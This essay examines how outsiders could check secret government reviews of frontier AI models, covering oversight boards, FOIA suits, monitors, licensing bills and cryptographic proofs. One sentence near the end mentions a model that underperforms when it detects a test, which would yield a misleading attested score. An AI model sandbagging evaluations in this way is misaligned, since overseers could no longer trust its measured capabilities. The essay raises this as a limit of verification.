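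In 2021 Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of American intelligence and the CIA to ask for an expedited declassification review of another of the board's reports, on the CIA. The CIA released their letter with parts blacked out, and a privacy group was still in court over the missing parts four years later, according to the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

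The board is now much weaker. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one. Two of the three sued, and a judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The board still had no quorum at the end of 2025, so it could not open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Even at full strength, it probably couldn't examine a threshold for AI hacking, because its remit is counter-terrorism.

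None of these bodies appears to have published a review of the AI benchmark. The intelligence committees and the inspectors general at the Pentagon and the NSA seem best placed to do one. Outsiders would learn more from regular reports than from occasional ones, because an overseer's silence is reassuring only if they know it has examined the benchmark.

### An advocate who cannot consult the client

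In certain British court cases, a person facing secret evidence gets a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance who reads the evidence and argues for them in hearings they can't attend. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Karamjit Singh Chahal, whom Britain wanted to deport, had no proper way to challenge the secret case against him, and Parliament created special advocates the next year. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the affected person without the court's permission. This prevents leaks, but it also means the advocate often can't ask that person whether the evidence has an innocent explanation.

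In *AF (No 3)* in 2009, the House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted the movements of suspected terrorists. The judges ruled that the government had to tell each man under an order enough about the allegations for him to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if the evidence stayed secret. Lawyers call this summary the gist. If the government won't disclose the gist, it can't rely on the material. The Home Secretary later dropped AF's order rather than reveal more.

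The duty to give the gist doesn't apply in every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination, had no automatic right to the gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake. A company whose product failed a secret test would have an even weaker claim under British law.

But the idea could work for AI. Officials who objected to a model could tell its developer only the gist, for example that the model had broken into a certain kind of network without help, and keep the tasks and scores secret. The developer could then dispute the finding or change the model. A special advocate could read the tasks and argue that they were unfair, but would need expert help. British special advocates have complained that they lack practical access to independent experts. The public would also learn little, because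 the gist goes to the affected party and the advocate's job is to protect that party's interests.

### Suing for the AI framework

Anyone can ask an American federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if it refuses. The judge considers the refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, participants, terms and legal authority of the White House framework for reviewing AI models, and on 1 September it sued. In its complaint, it argued that Congress can't oversee programmes whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review actions they can't identify, and that companies left out can't find out why.

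Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had already asked for an index of anything withheld, which courts call a Vaughn index after a 1973 case. It describes each record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, so that the requester can challenge that reason. For records that mix secret and releasable material, the group also asked how much was secret and how it was distributed through the document.

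The agencies replied on 30 October, despite what The Information describes as an agreement in September, by refusing to release anything in the categories still at issue. The index covers 30 records, or 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by an AI news site:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
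| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 act on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and privileged communications with lawyers or the president.

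Every record is secret, but the index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. This supports Axios' report that the government approved the partners for GPT-5.6. The agencies justify the secrecy by saying the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so it seems the labs supplied the names and officials cleared them. Nolan reported in August that much of the industry didn't know who the partners were either.

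Exemption 1 is harder to reconcile with the earlier record. In August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld all seven pages, partly on the grounds that they were classified. The official may have been wrong, officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain a few sensitive lines. The claim will be harder to defend if people without clearance read the framework at the August meeting with AI companies. Exemption 3 also fits poorly, because the 2015 act mainly protects information that companies give the government, while the framework sets out what the government tells companies.

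A judge could resolve much of this by reading the seven pages in private. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't review whether a record was properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Gerald Ford's veto, to let judges inspect records and decide that question. In practice, judges usually defer to a national security agency's explanation if it is detailed and plausible. When they do inspect a record, the requester's lawyers normally don't see it and no special advocate argues for release, so the judge hears from only one side about what it contains.

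Protect Democracy has a better argument against Exemption 5. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies can't use it to hide their "working law", the rules they have settled on and apply. A finished framework may be working law even if companies take part voluntarily, though a draft executive order isn't. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle privately read an unclassified presidential directive on global development that the government had withheld as a presidential communication. She ordered its release and criticised what she called governance by "secret law".

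Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested the framework too. He argues that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The privilege can protect some presidential communications even when an agency holds the copy, so his claim is too broad, but the privilege is a poor fit for a document that officials have shown to companies. Exemption 1 is a bigger obstacle, because it lets the government withhold the framework if it is properly classified. The rule against secret working law prevents withholding only under Exemption 5.

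In the index, the government pointed only to the May draft for the part of the request about legal authority. That draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers. Either the four agencies have no later legal opinion on the framework, or their search didn't find one.

No court appears to have ruled on these exemptions yet. Delays are common. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Protect Democracy got its index 12 weeks after asking, but only after it sued. Winning the case would reveal how the review works and perhaps who the trusted partners are, but not the threshold, because the group didn't ask for classified benchmarks or thresholds and the NSA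 isn't a defendant.

### Monitors that the government approves

A government can also require a company to hire a private monitor. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can allow a foreign purchase on conditions, such as keeping Americans' data away from the new owner. The company may then have to pay a government-approved monitor to check that it complies. The conditions are generally confidential, so outsiders can't read the standard the monitor applies, and they often don't know who the monitor is. A 2018 law requires the committee to ensure that the monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the companies, or no legal duty to put their interests first. That protection is useful, but the monitor still depends on a company for its fee.

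Outsiders usually learn of a breach only if the government announces it. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data or to report it promptly. Unusually, the announcement named the company. It also showed that T-Mobile's agreement with CFIUS contained rules on preventing and reporting such access.

Prosecutors use monitors too. In 2012 the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that had allowed drug traffickers to launder money, and accepted a monitor for five years. A customer with a complaint about his mortgage asked the court to release one of the monitor's reports, which ran to about 1,000 pages, and in 2016 Judge John Gleeson agreed to publish a redacted version. The government and the bank appealed, arguing that publishing it would show criminals where the bank's defences were weak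 and make its employees and foreign regulators less frank. An appeals court sided with them in 2017 on the narrower ground that the public had no right of access to the report because it wasn't a court document.

That ruling left the freedom-of-information route open. BuzzFeed sued for the same report, and in 2024 another appeals court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered what harm disclosure would do. The public may eventually see part of the report, with the rest redacted, but only years after HSBC's monitorship ended in 2017.

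100Reporters, a non-profit news organisation, brought a similar case to obtain the records of the monitor at Siemens, an engineering company that had pleaded guilty in a bribery case in 2008. Siemens and the monitor joined the lawsuit to oppose disclosure, and the court let the government withhold much of the material. Outsiders did know that the monitor was Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, so they could form a view of his competence and independence without reading his reports.

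### Reviewers without names

Outsiders need to know who a monitor is to judge whether the monitor is independent. In 2007, Chris Christie, then a federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft's consulting firm to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. Christie had worked under Ashcroft when Ashcroft was attorney general. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. Ashcroft may have done the work well, but critics could see the connection, Congress held a hearing, and the Justice Department issued new rules on choosing monitors. If the government had announced only that Zimmer had an independent monitor, critics would not have known about the connection.

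The journalist Dylan Tokar sued for the names of people whom companies had nominated as monitors in foreign bribery cases. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the public interest in the names outweighed the candidates' privacy.

Conflicts are likely when few people have the necessary expertise. Suppose that 50 people can judge how well an AI model hacks, and ten of them have recently worked for its developer. If an agency picks a panel of five at random, the chance that it includes at least one of the ten is

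$$1 - \frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} \approx 0.69.$$

If an ethics office identifies and excludes eight of the ten, the chance falls to about 23%. Outsiders who knew the panel members' names could look for the remaining two. If the panel is anonymous, outsiders have to trust the ethics office, and they may not know whether one exists.

There are good reasons for anonymity. A foreign intelligence service might target someone who knows where a secret threshold lies, and a reviewer may be more willing to fail a powerful company if its supporters can't find out who did it. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold its employees' names. But a developer that works alongside its reviewers will often learn who they are. It can then offer them jobs, and anonymity keeps the public from noticing when they accept.

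A few measures can help without naming anyone:

- The agency can publish its eligibility rules, including any cooling-off period, and have an outside body accredit the reviewers.
- Rotation can stop a reviewer from growing too close to one company. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years. Rotation is harder in a small field, and it increases the number of people who know the secret.
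- Reviewers can declare their interests to a third body, which can publish how many declared a conflict and how many withdrew. Many federal employees already file confidential financial statements with ethics officials, but those officials usually work for the same agency.

Group signatures, a cryptographic method, can also show that someone on an approved list signed a verdict without revealing who. With any of these measures, outsiders have to trust the body that keeps the list or reads the declarations. That is an improvement if the body is independent of both the agency and the developer, and if people know who runs it.

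### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for AI models and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. It recommends that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-government organisations that do long-term research for particular agencies. The United States has 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The federation suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

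These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. That gives them an advantage over a monitor or auditor paid by the developer. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when private assessors check cloud services for federal use.

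The weakness is that these centres lack independence from the government. The Pentagon sponsors all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre may be reluctant to tell its main customer that the threshold is wrong. Congress could reduce the problem by choosing a centre with a different sponsor and having it report to GAO or a congressional committee as well as to the Pentagon.

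The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. Finding the time may be harder than finding the resources, because the NSA would have to share the government's 30 days with the centre or ask for longer. A centre could avoid most of the delay by examining the tests and the threshold between releases, and checking only afterwards that officials had applied them properly to a particular model.

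The federation's other proposal, which would take less effort, is for NIST to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. An electricity company could then find out whether it qualified. Outsiders could ask why an organisation with no obvious role in critical infrastructure had received a model, but only if they knew who the partners were. Published criteria would be of limited use in checking for favouritism while the 28 messages remained secret.

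### Bills to approve evaluators

A bipartisan congressional draft in June would have required state-licensed verification organisations to audit AI developers twice a year, and shielded those organisations from some liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Of the recent frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia's law deals with verification organisations but imposes no requirements.

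The June draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, followed it in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two kinds of review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, roughly five companies fall into the second group.

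Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The three types of examiner compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act auditor | FRONTIER Act verifier | Evaluator in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None, but must have shown competence | Commerce Department licence | Registration and self-certification |
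| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest between auditor and developer, and pay can't depend on the result | Must show independence from the AI industry and report funding sources | Pay can't depend on the result |
| Reporting | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | At least every six months, to Commerce and the developer | To Commerce within 72 hours if there is an imminent serious risk |

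The FRONTIER Act requires the audit report to name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them. The developer can redact the published version for reasons such as national security, but has to justify each redaction and send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department.

The bill also gives licensed verifiers a reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is a stronger incentive than an auditor usually has. It may also make verifiers too cautious, or discourage good organisations from applying for a licence.

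Officials could also use licensing to punish a verifier for an unwelcome conclusion. The bill lists the grounds for revoking a licence and provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, but some of the grounds leave a lot to judgement. For example, a model's protection is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

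Anthropic's draft avoids this danger by giving the department almost no control over evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This prediction fits the general problem of letting a company choose and pay its own examiner, which the FRONTIER Act guards against better. Anthropic has promised to rewrite another part of its draft, on overriding state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act.

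Under both bills, the evaluators would examine developers and their models, not the NSA's tests. A licensed verifier could publicly criticise a company's safety framework without having the right to read the classified threshold that determines whether the government reviews the company's next model.

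## Can cryptography prove that a hidden rule was followed?

A cleared overseer can tell outsiders that officials followed a secret rule, but outsiders have to take her word for it. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a calculation anyone can check. It can show that an agency fixed a rule by a certain date and that a computer later applied that rule to particular data, without revealing the rule or the data. It can't show that the rule is good or that the data were accurate, and it works only for rules a computer can apply.

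### Sealing a rule

A commitment is a published value that binds its author to a hidden text or number. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares it to a document sealed in an envelope, so that nobody can read it and its author can't replace it.

The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string.

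Suppose the agency that tests the Model 7 padlock hashes its secret standard and prints the hash in a newspaper before the test. If a court later orders the agency to produce the standard, the judge can hash that document and compare the two hashes. If they match, the agency hasn't changed even a comma of the standard since the newspaper came out.

Hashing alone does not protect a short secret. If the agency hashed only its threshold of five minutes, anyone could hash every number from 1 to 60 and see which one matched. The agency therefore adds a long random string to the threshold before hashing, and keeps the string so it can open the commitment later.

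An agency can still seal meaningless text, or destroy what it needs to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues point out that a court could then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing text, but the court wouldn't know what the agency was hiding. The agency could also seal both a strict standard and a lenient one, and later open whichever suited it. To rule this out, it has to publish all its commitments in one official list and label each with its purpose, so that outsiders can see that each test has only one commitment.

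### Proof without disclosure

A cryptographic commitment hides its contents until someone opens it, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about those contents is true without revealing them.

Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain the idea with a story adapted from a book by Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles a pine tree has. His friend, a mathematician, pulls off a handful and asks him only how many she is holding. If he can count the tree's needles, he subtracts the new total from the old one and gives the right answer, which she checks by counting the handful. She still doesn't know how many needles the tree has, because he told her only a number she could have counted herself.

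If he is lying, he has to guess. When the handful is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 50, he has a 2% chance of guessing right once and a 0.04% chance of guessing right twice.

The warhead measurement with preloaded detectors is a physical version of the same idea. The digital version is much more general, because cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to turn any claim that a computer program can check into a zero-knowledge proof. The checking program is public, but the agency can keep its rule secret by treating it as one more piece of hidden data. The program then checks that the hidden rule, applied to the hidden input, gives the announced result.

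### A threshold of 60 and a score of 47

Suppose an agency gives each AI model a risk score, and a model passes if it scores no higher than a threshold. The threshold is 60 and one model scores 47. Both numbers are secret, and the agency wants to prove that the model passed.

It can use Pedersen commitments, which allow outsiders to do arithmetic on sealed numbers. Everyone agrees on a prime number $p$ and two other numbers, $g$ and $h$. To commit to a number $m$, the agency picks a random number $r$ and publishes

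$$C = g^m h^r \bmod p,$$

where "mod $p$" means the remainder after dividing by $p$. Real systems use enormous numbers, but $p = 263$, $g = 4$ and $h = 9$ are enough to show the method. With random numbers 25 and 10, the commitments to the threshold and the score are

$$C_T = 4^{60} \times 9^{25} \bmod 263 = 222, \qquad C_S = 4^{47} \times 9^{10} \bmod 263 = 178.$$

Anyone can now divide 222 by 178. In this arithmetic, that means finding the number which gives 222 when multiplied by 178. The answer is 149, because $178 \times 149 = 26{,}522$, which is 222 more than 100 times 263. Division subtracts the exponents, so

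$$\frac{C_T}{C_S} = 4^{60-47} \times 9^{25-10} = 4^{13} \times 9^{15} = 149 \pmod{263}.$$

So 149 is a commitment to 13. Outsiders know only that it hides the threshold minus the score, and they need to know that this difference isn't negative. If the agency opened the commitment to show them, a developer that had worked out its own score could add 13 and learn the threshold.

The agency instead gives a range proof. In binary, 13 is 001101, or $8 + 4 + 1$. The agency commits to each of the six digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without saying which. Outsiders raise the six commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, according to each digit's place, multiply the results and check that they get 149. (The agency picks its random numbers so that this works.)

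Six binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 63. The exponents in this small system start again from 0 after 130, so if the score had been 61, the difference of $-1$ would have become 130, which is too large for six digits. This argument relies on the threshold and the score also being between 0 and 63, which the agency can prove in the same way.

It remains to prove that a digit is 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, its commitment $B$ is simply $h^s$ for some secret $s$, and if the digit is 1, then $B/g$ is. Write $X$ for whichever of the two it is. To show that it knows $s$, the agency picks a random $k$ and sends $A = h^k$. The outsider sends back a random challenge $c$, the agency answers with $z = k + cs$, and the outsider checks that

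$$h^z = A X^c.$$

The agency can't reliably answer an unpredictable challenge without knowing $s$, and the random $k$ keeps $s$ hidden. To avoid revealing which case is true, the agency runs the test on both $B$ and $B/g$, using two challenges that must add up to the outsider's challenge. It can choose one of the two in advance, which lets it fake one test but not both. In practice, a hash of the agency's messages replaces the outsider's challenge, so the agency can publish the whole proof for anyone to check.

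For every possible score from 0 to 130, exactly one random number would produce the commitment 178, so no computer, however powerful, can determine the score from the commitment alone.

It is less certain that the agency can't change the score after committing to it. Anyone who knows that $4^{83} = 9 \pmod{263}$ can reopen 178 as a commitment to a score of 20, with 34 as the random number. Trial and error quickly finds the exponent when the numbers are this small. No known computer can find it at the sizes used in practice, though a large quantum computer could. The agency also must not choose $h$ itself, because it could pick one for which it already knows the exponent. So if the NSA committed to its AI threshold in this way, the commitment would never reveal the threshold, but outsiders would bear the risk that the NSA had computers powerful enough to let it change the threshold later.

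If the agency lowered its threshold from 60 to 55, it could use the same method to prove that the new one was stricter. It could also prove that its threshold was no higher than a public ceiling of 70. Outsiders could then debate whether 70 was low enough, even though they couldn't see the threshold itself.

### From one number to a whole decision

The comparison of 60 with 47 doesn't show where the 47 came from. Kroll and colleagues describe a scheme that covers more of the decision. The authority commits separately to its rule, the inputs in a particular case and the outcome. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to those inputs produces that outcome. In an AI review, the rule would be the tests and the threshold, the input would be the model, and the outcome would be whether the model is covered.

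The authority publishes the commitment to the rule before it knows whose cases it will decide, and uses the same commitment for every case. This shows that everyone faced the same rule and that officials didn't write it with one company in mind. If a developer challenges a decision, a court can order the authority to open the commitments and check that the contents match. The authority can also prove properties of a decision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different. Officials accused of cronyism could similarly prove that a result would have been the same with another developer's name on the model.

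Decisions that involve chance need extra care, because an official can repeat the draw. Suppose a test uses 100 questions picked at random from a secret pool of 1,000, and a model has a 10% chance of passing on any one draw. An official who secretly draws 20 times has an 88% chance of finding at least one set of questions that the model passes, and can then report only that result.

As a remedy, Kroll and colleagues propose computing every random choice from a single starting number, called a seed, that no interested party controls. For example, the authority could make the seed by combining a number it committed to long before, a number supplied by the developer and an identifier for the case. NIST also publishes random numbers that anyone can use, but Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust them because the NSA undermined a method for generating random numbers that NIST had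 standardised. This distrust would be a particular drawback in a review where the NSA's director has a say over the threshold.

Bamberger and colleagues propose keeping the rule secret but making public how it is certified. In their example, the US tax authority keeps secret the program that picks which taxpayers to audit, but a review board publishes the procedure for certifying such programs. The procedure might limit what the program may look for, or require tests on sample cases to detect bias. Each audit would then come with a proof that a certified program had selected the taxpayer. They suggest a similar approach for bank stress tests. Outsiders would learn more from this than from a proof of consistency alone, because they could read and criticise the certification procedure.

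### Secret laws and sealed court orders

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses the harder case in which the law itself is secret. In its design, an agency records its actions on a public ledger that nobody can rewrite. Both the entries and the rules are hidden, but the agency can prove that the entries obey the rules. It can't back-date an entry, and it remains accountable for deletions. One variant makes an agency pay a fine that depends on what a hidden record contains. The design could run on Ethereum, an existing public ledger.

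A cryptographic proof would show whether officials had followed their own rule, but if the rule let them do whatever they liked, they could always produce a valid proof. The proof is informative only if outsiders know something about the rule from another source, such as an overseer who has read it or a further proof that it contains a particular limit.

Goldwasser and Park also worked on a more practical project, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), which studied court orders that require American technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. In 2016 US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that many supposedly temporary seals become permanent because courts forget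 them. There had also been allegations of abuse. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Under the proposed system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date the seal ends. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data and proves that the request names the same account as the order. The company does something similar for the data it hands over. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

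Frankle and colleagues built the proofs and measured them on a computer with 16 processor cores, using texts of up to 1,232 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking a match with one order took a few milliseconds, and with one of 1,000 orders about a third of a second. These times are short compared with the paperwork, which already takes hours or days.

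They also tested a way for judges to publish joint statistics without revealing their own figures. Each judge splits a count into random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. With three courts, for instance, a judge who had issued seven orders might send 512, $-230$ and $-275$. Each court sees a meaningless number, but the shares from all the judges add up to the true total. Once the shares had arrived, adding up the figures for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes for about 250 judges. Agencies that review AI models could use the same method to publish their combined count of models that raised concerns.

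The proofs rely on a one-off set-up that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions do the set-up together, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its part of the numbers. An agency that did the set-up alone could forge a proof of any claim about its secret rule, so outsiders would want a court or an independent group to take part. Some other proof systems need no secret set-up.

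Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to record what they actually did. If a law enforcement agency and a company agree to bypass the ledger, it will show nothing wrong. The researchers rely on judges to notice the bypass when the data turn up as evidence in a trial. The secret review of an AI model has no later step like a trial, where someone would routinely check the ledger against what happened.

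The work was a proof of concept. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace it once it "becomes reality", according to a news release from MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

### A hidden model and a hidden test

AI evaluation often involves two secrets: the developer's model weights (the numbers that training produced) and the agency's test.

Zero-knowledge proofs can already verify a test result while keeping the model secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on public data. This would be useful for checking a company's benchmark claims. Hiding the test as well is harder, because whoever computes the proof normally has to know all the secrets in it. The developer and the agency could compute the proof jointly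 without showing each other their secrets, but that adds a great deal of work.

Even the simpler version takes a lot of computation. A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A test of 500 questions with 100 tokens each therefore involves about 400 trillion multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that zkLLM, a system built for this purpose, could prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 questions would take about five days, and frontier models are much larger.

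A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is much faster but requires trust in the hardware. It is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with this key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

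*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a hidden model with a hidden test. The developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of that model and that test. The attested result goes into a public log. Later, a customer can use the model in another enclave, which attests that the model is the one that got the logged result. Few other methods link the tested model so directly to the one in use.

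The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on Amazon's cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the enclave with two ordinary set-ups:

| Set-up | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a standard processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
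| Standard processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary is for the standard processor without an enclave, so adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Most of the extra cost comes from the slow processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times. But the ones they considered couldn't combine several processors in one enclave, which the largest models need.

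Fitting the model into the enclave required compressing it, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally dangerous. For example, the full model might pass a hacking test that the compressed model failed.

There have been few pilots of enclave testing. The non-profit OpenMined has used enclaves for evaluation, but Schnabl and colleagues consider its system too specific and hard to reproduce. Their own prototype used a small open model and public tests, so the trial involved no real secrets.

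Enclaves also have a history of security flaws. Researchers have recovered secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and have broken some protections by interfering with the hardware or its memory. Attestations help a little because they identify the software version, which lets users reject versions with known flaws. Even so, an agency might reasonably refuse to put classified tests on a machine that someone else controls, and a developer might refuse to put its weights on one in a government building.

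Everyone must also trust the hardware manufacturer, which in the prototype is Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three makes has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is about one in 8,000, while the chance that at least one is flawed is 14%.

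### A signature without a name

Cryptography can also show that a reviewer was approved without revealing who they are. In a group signature scheme, a manager gives each approved reviewer a private key. Anyone can use a single public key to check that some member of the group signed a verdict, but can't tell which one. Frankle and colleagues suggest group signatures for judges who don't want criminals to notice which court has approved surveillance.

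The manager, or someone else given a special key, can unmask the signer. If the agency holds that key, a reviewer who fails a politically favoured company may not feel protected, and if nobody outside the agency holds it, outsiders can't investigate a suspicious verdict. The agency could split the key among, say, a court, an inspector general and a professional body, so that it takes any two of them to name a signer. In a related scheme, the ring signature, the signer picks a list of people's public keys and signs as one of them. There is no manager, and normally nobody can unmask the signer, which is safer for the reviewer but leaves no way to trace a corrupt one.

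A valid signature shows that the signer holds an approved key, but not that the signer read the standard or understands hacking, or even that the approved person kept the key to themselves. Five signatures may come from one reviewer, unless the scheme reveals when the same key signs a verdict twice. If ten of the 50 people on the approved list used to work for the developer, outsiders with no other information should assume a one-in-five chance that a given signature came from one of those ten. The agency could reduce that chance by drawing up a new list for each review that leaves out anyone with a conflict of interest, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever compiles the list, as they do with non-cryptographic ways of vouching for unnamed reviewers.

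### What a valid proof leaves open

| Tool | Fixed beforehand? | Applied as written? | Competent, independent reviewers? | Thing in use? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Yes, with a reliable date | Only if someone opens it | No | Identifies the tested file, once opened | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, with a dated commitment | Yes, if the rule is a program | No | Only if the product also comes with proofs | Can prove stated limits, such as a ceiling |
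| Enclave | Yes, if the test's hash was logged earlier | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No | Yes, if customers also use an enclave | No |
| Group signature | No | No | Shows only that the signer was approved | No | No |

Every "yes" in the table assumes honest inputs. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof about false data is meaningless for the real dispute. The problem is clearest for the padlock, because no program can pick a lock, so a technician has to time the attempt and type in "five minutes ten seconds". Cryptography protects that number from then on, whether or not it is true. An AI model is already a file, so an enclave can run the test itself. But if a developer submitted a weaker version, or one that underperforms when it detects a test, the enclave would accurately attest to a misleading score.

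Cryptography also cannot prove that a rule was followed if the rule depends on human judgement. The White House framework reportedly refers to models that pose a "national security risk". Officials would have to turn that phrase into measurements and thresholds that a program could apply before anyone could prove that a model met the description. If they prefer to decide case by case, they can commit to a panel's opinion and prove that approved people signed it, but they cannot prove that the opinion was sound.

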